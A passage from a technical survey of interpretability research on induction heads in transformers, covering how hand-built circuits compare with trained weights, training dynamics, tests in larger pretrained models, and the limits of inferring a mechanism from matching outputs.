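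*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses that measure on what appears to be the same two-layer model. Disabling the paths through the two induction heads changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token. That is far more than 0.053, but cancellation can't explain the entire gap. If losses average 0.160 before a change and 0.213 after it, the average absolute difference can be at most 0.373. The later experiment must have used different predictions or a different form of ablation, so the two results can't be used to work out how much cancellation there was in the first.

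Absolute differences also have a drawback, because they include the random noise that a borrowed text adds to individual predictions, even if that noise makes the model no worse overall. Redwood Research preferred averages partly because a hypothesis would otherwise have to explain the noise too.

A hypothesis can also score high by ruling out very little. If the hypothesis is that everything matters, nothing is replaced and the score is 100%. Each refinement above allowed the induction heads more information, so some improvement was expected, and the percentage means little unless we know what the hypothesis rules out. The researchers accepted a drop from 91% to 86% in exchange for a more specific account of the copy-finding heads.

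Random replacement can even make a hypothesis look better than it is. If two parts of a model always add the same error $e$, with variance $\sigma^2$, their total $2e$ has variance $4\sigma^2$. Taking the two errors from different texts makes them independent, and the variance of their total falls to $2\sigma^2$. The altered model is then less noisy than the real one, and this reduction in noise counts in the hypothesis's favor.

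In comments on Redwood Research's post, one reader worried that the method is too strict about what counts as a circuit. This worry has some support because errors multiply, so three claims that each recover 90% would together recover only about 73%. But another commenter had applied the method to published explanations of how small models do modular arithmetic and found that the explanations held up quite well.

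A few months after publication, one of the paper's authors wrote of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." This author would have seen a result like 95% as a sign that the explanations were basically correct, but was unsure how useful a partly correct explanation is. The author suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, a listed author who may be the same person, still called the measure by far the most reasonable available. He thought the experiments had shown that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed, and results like these helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

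## Whether training arrives at the hand-built solution

Doing more than literal induction helps a model predict web text, so it isn't surprising that the one-token rule accounts for only part of what a trained model's induction heads do. A fairer test is to train a small model only on a copying task, where the rule alone gives nearly every answer. If the trained weights still differ from the hand-built ones, the variety of ordinary text can't be the reason.

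### Setting trained weights beside the construction

Bietti and colleagues designed a task that combines copying with predicting from character frequencies. Each sequence has 256 characters. Within a sequence, each of a few "trigger" characters is always followed by the same successor, but that successor changes from one sequence to the next. After any other character, the next one follows the usual frequencies in a sample of Shakespeare. A model can memorise those frequencies, but it has to look up a trigger's successor in the sequence.

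A two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted these successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, and with 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

Training produced the general induction rule, in which the head responds to every repeated character, only when the triggers varied and the data therefore required it. When the triggers were fixed, the head responded only to those characters. The outer-product construction covers both cases, because its sum can run over some tokens or all of them.

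To compare individual matrices, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model. They froze the embeddings, the unembedding and most of the value and output matrices at random values, and fixed the query matrices to the identity, leaving three attention matrices to be learned. According to the construction, the first should pair each position with the one before it, the second should pair each token with its copied version, and the third should map each attended token to the matching output. They measured each trained matrix's recall, which is the share of these pairs for which the matrix scored the right partner above all others.

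The trained model reached near-perfect accuracy on the copied characters, and plots of its weights clearly show the predicted pairs. But the pairs differ in strength, while the construction gives them all the same strength. The first matrix is weaker at late positions, probably because finding a trigger's first occurrence is enough, and that usually comes early. The second is weaker for some triggers, apparently the rarer ones, such as capital letters.

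Recall can't detect such differences because it depends only on which partner ranks first. If the right position scores 1 and 255 others score 0.9, recall is perfect, but the head gives the right position only 0.4% of its attention. A comparison with a hand-built circuit therefore needs to measure the size of the gap as well as the ranking.

Freezing some parameters also fixed part of the solution in advance, because training could not change how the first head stores the previous token. Bietti and colleagues then trained a version with a standard MLP, layer normalisation and no frozen parameters, and its recall curves looked similar.

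*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* gives a closer comparison because its first model is an ordinary attention-only transformer with two layers, one head per layer, and no frozen parts. The input is a list of item-label pairs followed by one of the items, and the model has to give that item's label. There are only 32 tokens and 32 positions, so one can write out every score the model can compute.

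These tables look much like the one-hot circuit. In the first layer, the largest entries pair each position with the one before it, as in the shift matrix $M$. In the second layer, they pair the current token with the first head's copy of the same token, and in the output, they pair the token the second head retrieved with itself. The second-layer and output tables are both close to a multiple of the identity. The other entries contain some noise, which the paper attributes to random initialisation and random batches.

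### From 28 blocks to three numbers

The same paper explains why training should end up with such tidy matrices, at least in a modified model. This model appends each head's output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so nothing overlaps. It has no separate value or output matrices, and it merges the query and key matrices into one. If items, labels and position vectors all have $D$ dimensions, the weights form 28 blocks of size $D \times D$.

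The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the exact average gradient over all possible data, and that the data distribution stays the same if one rotates all the item and label vectors together, or all the position vectors. Since these rotations don't change the distribution, they can't change the average gradient. A matrix $A$ that satisfies $E A E^\top = A$ for every rotation $E$ must be a multiple of the identity. Items and labels occupy the same dimensions, so a block that compares or copies them can only be a multiple of the identity. A block that would link an item or label to a position vector must stay at zero.

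Position blocks can also contain a swap matrix, because the task gives each label its item's position vector with the two halves swapped. Each position block is therefore the sum of an identity term and a swap term. There are 3 free numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output, so training can change only 19 numbers, however large $D$ is.

In an ordinary training run, three of the 19 became much larger than the rest:

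- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label that has stored the same item.
- $\gamma$ copies the attended label to the output.

Together these make up the induction circuit, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ correspond to the two score gains in the hand-built version. When the researchers held the other 16 numbers at zero, the circuit formed in almost the same way but slightly faster.

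The neuroscientist Gautam Reddy had already described induction with three numbers in 2023. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* explains that his model sets the attention scores directly and that its parameters correspond exactly to $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The model is useful for studying how the circuit's parts grow together, but it assumes those parts exist. It has no weight matrices that could have learned a different solution, so it can't show that training favors this one. The 19-number theorem partly addresses this limitation, but for a model that is also strongly simplified.

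### The output forms first

Someone building the circuit by hand naturally starts with the previous-token head, since the induction head depends on it, but in training the induction head develops first.

Bietti and colleagues showed this by freezing some matrices for the first 300 training steps. The query and key matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned its pairs. The output matrix could learn on its own, while attention was still spread evenly over the whole text. The right successor is always somewhere in the context and other characters may not be, so an even average already favours the right answer a little. Once the output matrix works, attending to the right place reduces the loss, so the second layer can start to learn where that is. The second layer learned more easily with the first layer frozen than the first did with the second frozen.

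The second layer can learn to match stored predecessors before the first layer stores them, because a first-layer head that attends evenly to everything so far also picks up a little of the previous token. In the item–label task, the label right after an item averages over fewer tokens than any later label, so it contains the largest share of that item, which is enough signal for the second layer to start learning.

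Bietti and colleagues also prove that three gradient steps, one for each matrix in this order, can produce the whole circuit. The proof uses a simplified task and unlimited data. It also fixes the order of the steps, so the freezing experiments are better evidence for that order.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* proves that, in the three-number model with $N$ item–label pairs in the context, $\gamma$ passes ½ first, after a time proportional to $N$, followed by $\beta$ and then $\alpha$, both after a time proportional to $N^2$. The correct label makes up about one part in $2N$ of an even average over the context, so the signal for $\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The first layer's even average also dilutes the signal for $\beta$, which adds another factor of $1/N$. For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the circuit take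 about four times as long to appear.

This result needs further assumptions, including that the vectors are exactly orthogonal and that the question is always about the last pair. The threshold of ½ is also low. With 32 pairs, the final item can attend to 65 positions, so even with a perfect first layer, $\beta = ½$ would put only about 2.5% of the attention on the right label. The theorem gives the time when the circuit starts to form, but the gain must grow much larger before the circuit works well.

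### Why the loss drops suddenly

The loss usually stays flat for a long time and then drops quickly, rather than falling in steps as one might expect if the parts appear one after another. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* investigates this by fixing parts of the computation at their ideal values throughout training, which the paper calls clamping.

Each input was two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that showed one of the two characters again. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to get them from the context. Accuracy first stuck at about 50%, because the model had learned to choose one of the two labels in the context but not how to pick the correct one. It then rose to 99.99%. The model also did well on characters that were not in its training data and on new combinations of labels, so it had learned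 a general rule.

For the clamping experiments, the researchers kept only one second-layer head.

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | flat, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| previous-token attention | everything else | much the same |
| the whole first layer | matching and copying | flat, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| copying | first layer and matching | briefly flat, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
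| first layer and copying | matching | close to a smooth decline |
| first layer and matching | copying | a smooth decline |

The paper concludes that three parts depend on each other: the first layer, the matching of queries with keys, and the copying of the label to the output. This delays learning, because no part learns quickly until the others have made some progress. A simple product shows why. Suppose a model has to learn three numbers whose product is 1, with loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. The push on $a$ is $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers are 0.1, the push is about 0.01. If $a$ is 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are already 1, the push is 0.9, about 90 times as strong.

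The experiments show what makes each part slow to learn. Matching took longer with more kinds of characters, and copying took much longer with more labels, but neither change slowed the other part. This fits the hand-built circuit, where having more possible outputs makes copying harder and hardly affects matching. The experiments don't establish which part *must* come first, because each run starts with the fixed parts already finished.

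### Several heads where the construction has one

All eight heads in the second layer of the model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* behaved to some extent like induction heads. The strongest one reached about 98% accuracy when the researchers switched off the other seven, and those seven together also reached about 98% without it. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference, so someone who tested them one at a time might have concluded that they did nothing.

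The model could have learned the task with only one second-layer head. When the researchers allowed just one from the start, any of the eight worked, but the model learned more slowly. The extra heads seem to be useful mainly during training, because progress in any one of them reduces the loss for all.

The wiring was also less tidy than in the construction. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. The researchers also found noticeable V-composition, which is exactly zero in the one-hot circuit. In a four-head version of the Shakespeare task, Bietti and colleagues found that one head accounted for most of the attention to the previous token, while several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour.

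A builder can split the one-hot induction head into eight copies, each with an eighth of the output gain, without changing the algorithm or its predictions. A single trained head may therefore look too weak compared with the hand-built one, even if the layer as a whole follows the rule.

### When the task allows a shortcut

A copying task doesn't always require induction. A hobbyist trained small attention-only models on 24-letter sequences, each a random six-letter block repeated four times. Since the block length never changed, a model could predict everything after the first block by attending five positions back, whatever the letters were. Induction that matches a single token does worse here, because nearly half of the blocks contain some letter more than once.

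Copying from a fixed distance would give an average loss of at most 0.81. A two-layer model reached 1.40, and a one-layer model with smeared keys did slightly better at 1.24, so neither found the best solution. The hobbyist then worked out the models' mechanisms from their weights and attention patterns, and used them to predict where the models would fail.

The direct path from the embedding to the output lowered the logit of the current letter in both models. This usually helps, since the next letter is most likely to be one of the others in the block. But it should hurt on blocks such as AABBCC, and it did, with a loss of 2.31 on such sequences in both models. These are ordinary inputs for this task, but only about one random block in 17,600 has this form, so the 2.6 million training sequences would have included roughly 150 of them.

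The second prediction was about inputs that began with two different blocks, such as XYZRST ABCDEF, unlike any input in training. The hobbyist expected the two-layer model to continue with the first block, because it seemed to attend to the first copy of the next letter, and the one-layer model to continue with the second, because it seemed to attend to the latest copy.

| Loss on the last 12 letters | One layer, smeared keys | Two layers |
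|---|---|---|
| first block, twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| second block, twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

Both predictions were right, though the one-layer model's preference is weak. A hand-built induction circuit would predict 11 of the 12 letters when the second block repeats, because each letter has occurred before with the same successor. The two-layer model's loss was 6.42 per letter, much worse than the 3.26 from guessing uniformly, so it can't have been following the general induction rule, even though its weights showed K-composition with a first-layer head.

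Correctly predicting a model's behavior on new inputs is good evidence of understanding what the model does, but weaker evidence of understanding *how* it does it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that, on a synthetic task, attention patterns could reveal which algorithm a model followed even when the model did not use those patterns to implement the algorithm.

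### Reading a program out of trained weights

The comparisons so far start with the construction and look for it in the model. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead extract a program from a trained transformer, the reverse of what a compiler such as Tracr does.

They first rewrite the entire model in a variant of RASP that uses softmax. Each route through the heads becomes a variable, much as in the path expansion, and each `select` contains a matrix that compares tokens or positions directly. The rewrite is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, but a model with four layers of four heads becomes a program of about 16 million lines.

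The second step removes whatever the model doesn't need. Trainable switches replace inputs with constants, and training penalises changes in the model's output and the number of parts that remain. The method then tries to replace each remaining matrix with a simple one from a library, such as the identity or the shift matrix. Huang and colleagues accept the result if the program and the model make the same predictions at every tested position on at least 90% of inputs. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model and the four-layer model were both reduced to three-line programs.

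They applied the method to small models trained on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. It worked mainly on models that could handle the longer inputs:

| Tasks | Models handled longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|
| algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 |
| algorithmic | no (3 tasks) | 0 |
| formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 |
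| formal languages | no (3 tasks) | 0 |

A model trained to copy a string in which no token occurs twice does learn the induction program. The program extracted from it has the same two steps as the hand-written one, with the conditions `k == q-1` and `k == q`, and every matrix in it could be replaced with one from the library. It also has a few rules that the hand-written program lacks, which make the separator fetch the first token of the string and make the model stop at the end.

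This is stronger evidence than a match between the outputs of a model and a separately written program, because Huang and colleagues obtained their program by cutting down and simplifying the model's own computation. The method still leaves some room for finding the expected result. The library already contained the two matrices that induction needs, the program was allowed to disagree with the model on up to a tenth of inputs, and for each task the researchers kept the model that did best on longer inputs. Different random seeds could also give different programs, although these were often similar.

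A failure to recover a program is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues suggest that models which can't handle inputs longer than those in training have no short program to find, and the method failed on some of these models even when tested only on the training lengths. But the method can also fail for technical reasons. It recovered similar bracket-counting programs from the models for nesting depths of 2, 4 and 12, but failed at depth 3 because it could not make that model's layer normalisation linear.

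Training on the copying task also didn't always lead to the same solution. When tokens could repeat but each pair of neighbouring tokens was unique, the researchers extracted two different programs. One used an MLP to combine three tokens into a single variable at each position, and the other used only attention.

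## Checking the circuit in larger pretrained models

Researchers tested the induction circuit in two-layer models partly by multiplying the weights of pairs of heads. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, which makes 9,504 pairs in which one head can read from the other. At least one MLP sits between the two heads of every pair and may change what the earlier head wrote, but the product of the heads' matrices leaves out that change. Rotary encoding is another obstacle in models that use it, because it makes a head's QK circuit vary with the distance between tokens.

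In larger models, researchers examine attention and outputs, and intervene while the model runs. The hand-built circuit's predictions about where attention falls have held up well in these tests. The simplest version of the circuit also predicts that one matching token determines the target and that one head performs the computation, but neither is true in general.

### Repeated stories in GPT-2

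In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to treat whole words as tokens and compared its next-word predictions with people's on repeated passages from spoken stories. On a 65-word passage presented three times, an induction head should attend 64 words back in the second copy, and both 64 and 129 words back in the third. Two heads in layer 6 did so. Averaged over all heads in a layer, attention to the word after an earlier occurrence of the current word rose sharply at layer 6 and continued through layer 12.

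GPT-2 predicted the passages almost perfectly after a single presentation, which the one-token rule could not have done alone. In the 65-word passage, for example, "she" occurs three times, followed by "has", "had" and "really". Eight words in the passage have more than one successor, and together they occur 20 times. In the second copy, the one-token rule can predict the successor correctly at most once for each of these eight words, so it must get at least 12 of the 64 predictions wrong. Matching on two words would leave only one ambiguous pair, "we're both". GPT-2 must therefore use longer matches, its general knowledge of English, or both.

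To test whether the induction heads cause this recall, Vaidya and colleagues added a bias to the attention scores of one layer. The bias depended only on the distance between tokens, and they fitted it to make the model's accuracy more like that of people, who remember much less. When added to layer 6, it weakened the induction pattern in that layer and every later one. It also raised perplexity on ordinary, non-repeating text by more than 40%.

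They had expected the bias to work only in layers 6 to 12, but it made the model's predictions on repeated text more human-like in every layer, most strongly in layers 4 to 9. They suggest that induction heads may not be the only memory mechanism, or that the bias in earlier layers may change the input to the induction heads. The second explanation is plausible because the induction head in the hand-built circuit fails when the previous-token head fails, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

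### Heads that respond to more than the last token

A one-token head with a large gain should divide its attention equally among all earlier copies of a passage. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, tested this by giving Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. In layer 15, one induction head divided its attention roughly equally. Another favoured the most recent copy, and a third favoured the first. A fourth used all the copies but also attended to the tokens around each target.

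When they scrambled the third copy, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it. Matching on two tokens is enough to explain this. The current token usually has a different predecessor in the scrambled copy, so that copy matches on only one token, while the intact copies match on two. If the second match adds 3 to the attention score, each intact copy gets about 20 times as much attention as the scrambled one.

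Saanum and Schulz then made three different scrambles of the phrase and presented each one three times, in random order. Most of the heads attended more to earlier copies of the current scramble than to copies of the others. One head attended evenly to all the earlier copies during the first three presentations and only later shifted to the matching ones. Saanum and Schulz interpret this shift as a sign of adaptive learning, perhaps driven by a prediction error.

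There is little evidence that these heads learn to use context within a single text, though there is much stronger evidence that they use it. During the first presentation there is no earlier copy to attend to, and during the second there is only one, so the head cannot be selecting between matching and non-matching copies. Only the third presentation could distinguish learning from a fixed rule that matches two tokens.

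### Perturbing a single token

Attention plots show where a head attends but not how much it affects the model. In *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, Luick (2024) measured how one token affects all later positions. The input was a block of 64 random tokens, repeated once. Luick shrank one token's vector by 5% before the first layer and recorded how much the residual stream changed at the other positions.

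Suppose "fox" comes right after "brown" in the block given to the hand-built circuit. If the vector of the first "fox" shrinks by 5%, the induction head at the second "brown", 63 positions later, copies about 5% less. If the vector of the first "brown" shrinks by 5% instead, the first "fox" stores a weaker record of the token before it. With the gains chosen earlier for 1,000 positions, the attention from the second "brown" to the first "fox" falls from 99.0% to 97.8%, so the output at the second "brown", 64 positions after the change, shifts by only about 1%. Tokens before the first "brown" should have practically no effect on this prediction.

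In Gemma-2-2B, GPT-2-XL and Llama-3.2-3B, the response at the end of the model did peak at a distance of 63. In Gemma it declined gradually at greater distances, so tokens before the matching one also mattered. Heads that match on several tokens would produce this decline. But it could also come from information spreading from each token to later ones, and Luick saw a similar decline immediately after the perturbed token.

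In Gemma's early layers, the strongest response was at 64, and it moved to 63 mainly between layers 15 and 20 of 26. Pointer arithmetic would produce this order, because it finds the earlier copy of the current token first. A K-composition circuit could also produce it if the model has separate heads that attend to copies of the current token, as Redwood Research's two-layer model did. We therefore can't tell from the shift which algorithm the model uses. The transition was similarly smooth in GPT-2-XL, but in Llama the peak moved several times in the early layers before settling at 63.

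MLPs contributed about as much as attention to Gemma's response at 63, while the hand-built circuit has no MLPs. However, MLPs can't move information between positions, so they must have been transforming information that attention had already moved. Luick also measured changes in the residual stream rather than in the model's predictions, so part of the response may be unrelated to predicting the right token.

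All the blocks had the same length, so a head that always looked 63 positions back would have produced the same peak. This explanation is unlikely for GPT-2 Small, at least, because Vaidya and colleagues used passages of different lengths.

Luick also found that the response grew in proportion to the perturbation for small perturbations, and calls this a universal property of language models. Any smooth function behaves this way for small enough changes. The range over which it held is informative, but it isn't evidence for a particular circuit.

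### Switching the heads off

If induction heads do the copying, a model without them should perform at chance. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* tested this on synthetic sequences by setting the output of every induction head in three Qwen2.5 models to zero. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

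The two smaller models therefore depended on these heads, as the hand-built circuit does. The largest model must have reached the answer another way, possibly through a different mechanism or through induction heads too weak to make the list.

Weak induction heads also complicate the control, because a random selection of heads may include some. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) ranked heads by their attention on a block of 1,000 common tokens followed by an exact copy. It then removed heads starting with the highest-ranked, and drew its control heads only from outside the top 300.

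*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* removed the top 1% and 3% of induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B, about 10 and 31 of the model's roughly one thousand heads. Both removals reduced its performance on tasks that require recognising a pattern. These results show that the heads are necessary for some tasks, but not that they find their targets in the way the construction does.

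### Attention alone or the whole head

The prefix-matching score doesn't measure what a head does with the token it finds. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, encountered this limitation while looking for the training texts that help an induction head form. In small Pythia models, they estimated how much each training text would change a chosen measure of the head, called a probe. When they retrained the models, duplicating the highest-ranked texts made induction heads form sooner, and leaving those texts out made the heads form later. Doing the same with randomly chosen texts had little effect. Many of the top texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files.

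Their main probe ran the head on repeated random blocks and measured how much the head's output raised the logit of the correct next token, so it covered all four weight matrices. A comparison probe measured only whether the head attended to the right position, and the texts chosen with it did less to promote the induction head.

In the previous section's small models, copying had to work partly before the head could learn where to attend. Texts that teach copying may therefore also improve attention, and a probe that uses only queries and keys would underestimate how much these texts help.

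Attention did indicate when the head worked, though. Chen and colleagues also gave Pythia-14M sequences in which a random triple A B C appeared once and then A B appeared again. They set the induction head's output to zero and measured how far the logit of C fell. Over training, this drop followed the same pattern as the prefix-matching score. The score is therefore a reasonable way to track a known induction head, but it doesn't measure everything that makes the head form.

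The role of an individual head was less stable in a larger model. Changing the training data of Pythia-14M moved no head's induction score by more than about 0.1, and most scores moved in the same direction. In Pythia-160M, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. Comparing a hand-built head with one trained head may therefore give a different result for another training run, even if the model as a whole does about as much induction.

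### Replacing heads with programs

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced the attention of trained heads with ordinary code. They recorded each head's attention on passages from TinyStories and gave the strongest 2.5% of the attention weights to the language model Claude Sonnet 4. Claude wrote a Python function to compute the head's attention matrix from the text alone, then revised it once after it was given feedback on where the function had done best and worst. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, for about $150.

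To compare a program's attention $\hat A$ with the real attention $A$, they used

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{q,k} \min\big(A(q,k),\, \hat A(q,k)\big)}{\sum_{q,k} \max\big(A(q,k),\, \hat A(q,k)\big)} .$$

If each row of both matrices sums to one and a share $f$ of the attention agrees, the overlap is $f/(2-f)$. An overlap of 69% means about 82% of the attention agrees.

| Model | Heads | Mean overlap of the best program |
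|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 69% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 79% |

The fourth model, BERT, processes text in both directions, and the programs fitted it less well. Each head's best program is the highest-scoring one in the model's whole collection, and Claude had often written it for a different head. The averages also hide many failures, since a substantial fraction of heads had an overlap below 40%.

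Hayes and colleagues then replaced the attention of some heads in the models with the programs' attention. They kept the trained value and output matrices, as in the earlier test that gave heads in two-layer models ideal attention. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16%, which corresponds to an increase in loss of about 0.15 nats per token. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy didn't fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30 to 40% of the heads.

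The wrong attention pattern can do far more damage. In TinyLlama, replacing only 5% of the heads with a simple positional pattern raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. But some of the programs' success may have little to do with what they compute. Some models answered questions better after a few replacements, which Hayes and colleagues suggest may resemble the effect of pruning, or removing heads that a model doesn't need.

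They replaced the heads with the highest overlap first. Many heads attend mainly to the first token, a pattern that is easy to write as a program. If such a head copies almost nothing from that token, as in the small models of Elhage and colleagues, then replacing it with a correct program gives nearly the same result as removing it. This could also help explain why overlap predicted so well how much a replacement hurt performance, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in every model. A replacement is evidence for a program only to the extent that the program does better than switching the head off.

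Hayes and colleagues don't identify any of their programs as an induction rule, so the study doesn't show how well such a rule would match a head's attention. A high overlap also wouldn't prove that a program and a head follow the same rule. Suppose an induction head attends to the first token at the 80% of positions where it finds no match, and to the correct successor at the other 20%. A program that always attends to the first token has an overlap of $0.8/1.2 = 67\%$ with this head, close to the GPT-2 average, even though it does no induction.

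On a repeated random sequence, the same program would be wrong at nearly every position of the second copy, while the four-line induction program would be right at nearly all of them if the head matches on one token. Replacing a known induction head with each program in turn, and comparing the results with those from zeroing the head, would test the hand-built rule directly.

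## Why matching outputs do not settle the mechanism

If one program can replace a head, a different program might replace it equally well. Many sets of weights, and sometimes several algorithms, give the same outputs on every input in a test.

Some of this freedom is harmless. If one multiplies a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix $G$ and its key matrix by $(G^{-1})^\top$, the QK circuit stays the same:

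$$(G W_Q)^\top (G^{-1})^\top W_K = W_Q^\top G^\top (G^\top)^{-1} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

Two attention heads can compute the same scores on every input even when the numbers in their matrices are completely different. Comparing their QK and OV circuits instead of the separate matrices removes this ambiguity.

The two induction algorithms are harder to distinguish. When the current token has occurred exactly once before, K-composition and pointer arithmetic both attend to the token that followed it and predict that token. For example, both attend from the second "brown" to "fox" and predict "fox". On a repeated block of distinct tokens, they can have the same loss on the copied tokens, and their induction heads can have the same prefix-matching and copying scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes induction heads as typically relying on K-composition, but none of these measurements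 could confirm that for a particular model.

Removing the first head's output at a single position does separate them:

| Where the tester removes the first head's output | K-composition | Pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| at "fox" | finds no match | still predicts "fox" |
| at the second "brown" | still predicts "fox" | has no pointer to follow |
| at every position | fails | fails |

The last row is the usual ablation of a whole head, which can't tell the two algorithms apart.

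Two models can implement the same algorithm in different layers. In a model with three layers of one head each, the previous-token head and the induction head can be in layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies how the starting weights affect which of these three induction circuits dominates after training. To identify the dominant circuit, the researchers rebuilt the trained model three times, keeping only one circuit's parameters each time, and picked the version with the lowest loss.

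### Two programs with the same answers

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) uses Tracr to compile two programs that detect a "b" right after an "a". The direct program checks in one step that the previous token is "a" and the current token is "b". The decomposed program checks these two conditions separately, then combines the results. The programs' outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of one to four letters.

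The experiment tests which directions in the residual stream explain each program's response to its own ablation, rather than comparing the effects of ablating the same part of both programs. At four intermediate steps, one in the direct program and three in the decomposed one, Lžičař removed the pair of features that the compiler had put there and recorded how the logits changed. He then tested other pairs of directions. For each pair, he calculated how the logits respond to small changes in the strength of each direction, fitted the two strengths on three quarters of the strings, and used them to predict the ablation's effect on the rest. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and an error of 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

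| Ablated step | Compiler's pair | Best other named pair | Best of 500 random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct: previous token | 0 | 0.69 | 0.057 |
| decomposed: previous token | 0 | 0.69 | 0.030 |
| decomposed: current token is b | 0 | 0.67 | 0.058 |
| decomposed: previous token is a | 0 | 0.69 | 0.009 |

The compiler's pair of directions did best every time, but the compiler also produced the target, and some random pairs came close. In one control, at the programs' final step, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's. In a second control, Lžičař let the two directions mix freely instead of only changing in strength, and almost every random pair tied with the compiler's in three of the four cases.

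Each of the four ablations changed the prediction at 17 of the 98 positions. The rule is true at exactly 17 positions, so all four ablations may turn every "yes" into a "no". In that case, the two programs would agree even after ablation. They still differ in which parts someone can change separately, because only the decomposed program has a variable for "the current token is b".

Lžičař makes this precise by counting the independent ways in which small changes to a mechanism can alter its predictions. Addition modulo 5 has 25 questions and 5 possible answers. In a lookup table, the logits for each question can be changed separately. Adding the same number to all five logits for a question doesn't affect the predictions, so the table allows 25 × 4 = 100 independent changes. A shared rule that depends only on the difference between a proposed answer and the correct one allows only 4, and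 each of them affects all 25 questions.

We can't tell from the count which mechanism a network has learned. The count for the same trained network was 100 when all its weights could change and 4 when Lžičař allowed only changes that fit the shared rule. It was also 100 and 4 for untrained networks. An induction head is similarly ambiguous, because its outputs are the same whether we describe its matching table as one gain $\beta$ for the whole vocabulary or as 50,000 separate gains that happen to be equal.

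### When two interpretations are equivalent

Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two models work the same way without first describing how either works. They call a model an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes the model. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so the procedure samples them:

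1. Make variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one model's internal representations into another's.
3. Count how often a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.

If both models have the same interpretation, a model's own variant should be closer about half the time. The score, called congruity, is $1 - |2f - 1|$, where $f$ is the share of comparisons in which the model's own variant is closer. Congruity is 1 at $f = 0.5$, 0.2 at $f = 0.9$ and 0 at $f = 1$.

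They tested the method on the six programs for which they had made 100 variants each. All six check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs hardly differed. Models with the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

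Sun and Toneva also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

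The first step requires a known circuit. If that circuit is incomplete, changing the "unimportant" components may also change the mechanism. There is also a theoretical limit. Sun and Toneva prove that similar representations imply similar interpretations, but the bound gets weaker as the implementations of each interpretation become more varied. The bound is therefore weak for vague interpretations, whose implementations vary widely.

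Whether two circuits count as the same mechanism also depends on how detailed the description is. K-composition and pointer arithmetic are the same mechanism when described as "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed", but they differ once the description includes what the first head stores. Researchers have to choose the level of detail that suits their purpose, since it can't be determined by measurement.

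### Using a mechanism to prove a bound

One can also judge an account of a mechanism by how much it helps in a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer attention-only transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Across 151 random seeds, the models were right on an average of 99.92% of inputs.

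The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ inputs. This takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations, and each additional number in the input multiplies the number of inputs by 64. A compact proof uses knowledge of the mechanism to check fewer cases and proves a lower bound on the accuracy.

The head's score for a number rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by one, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40. The OV circuit then copies what the head attends to.

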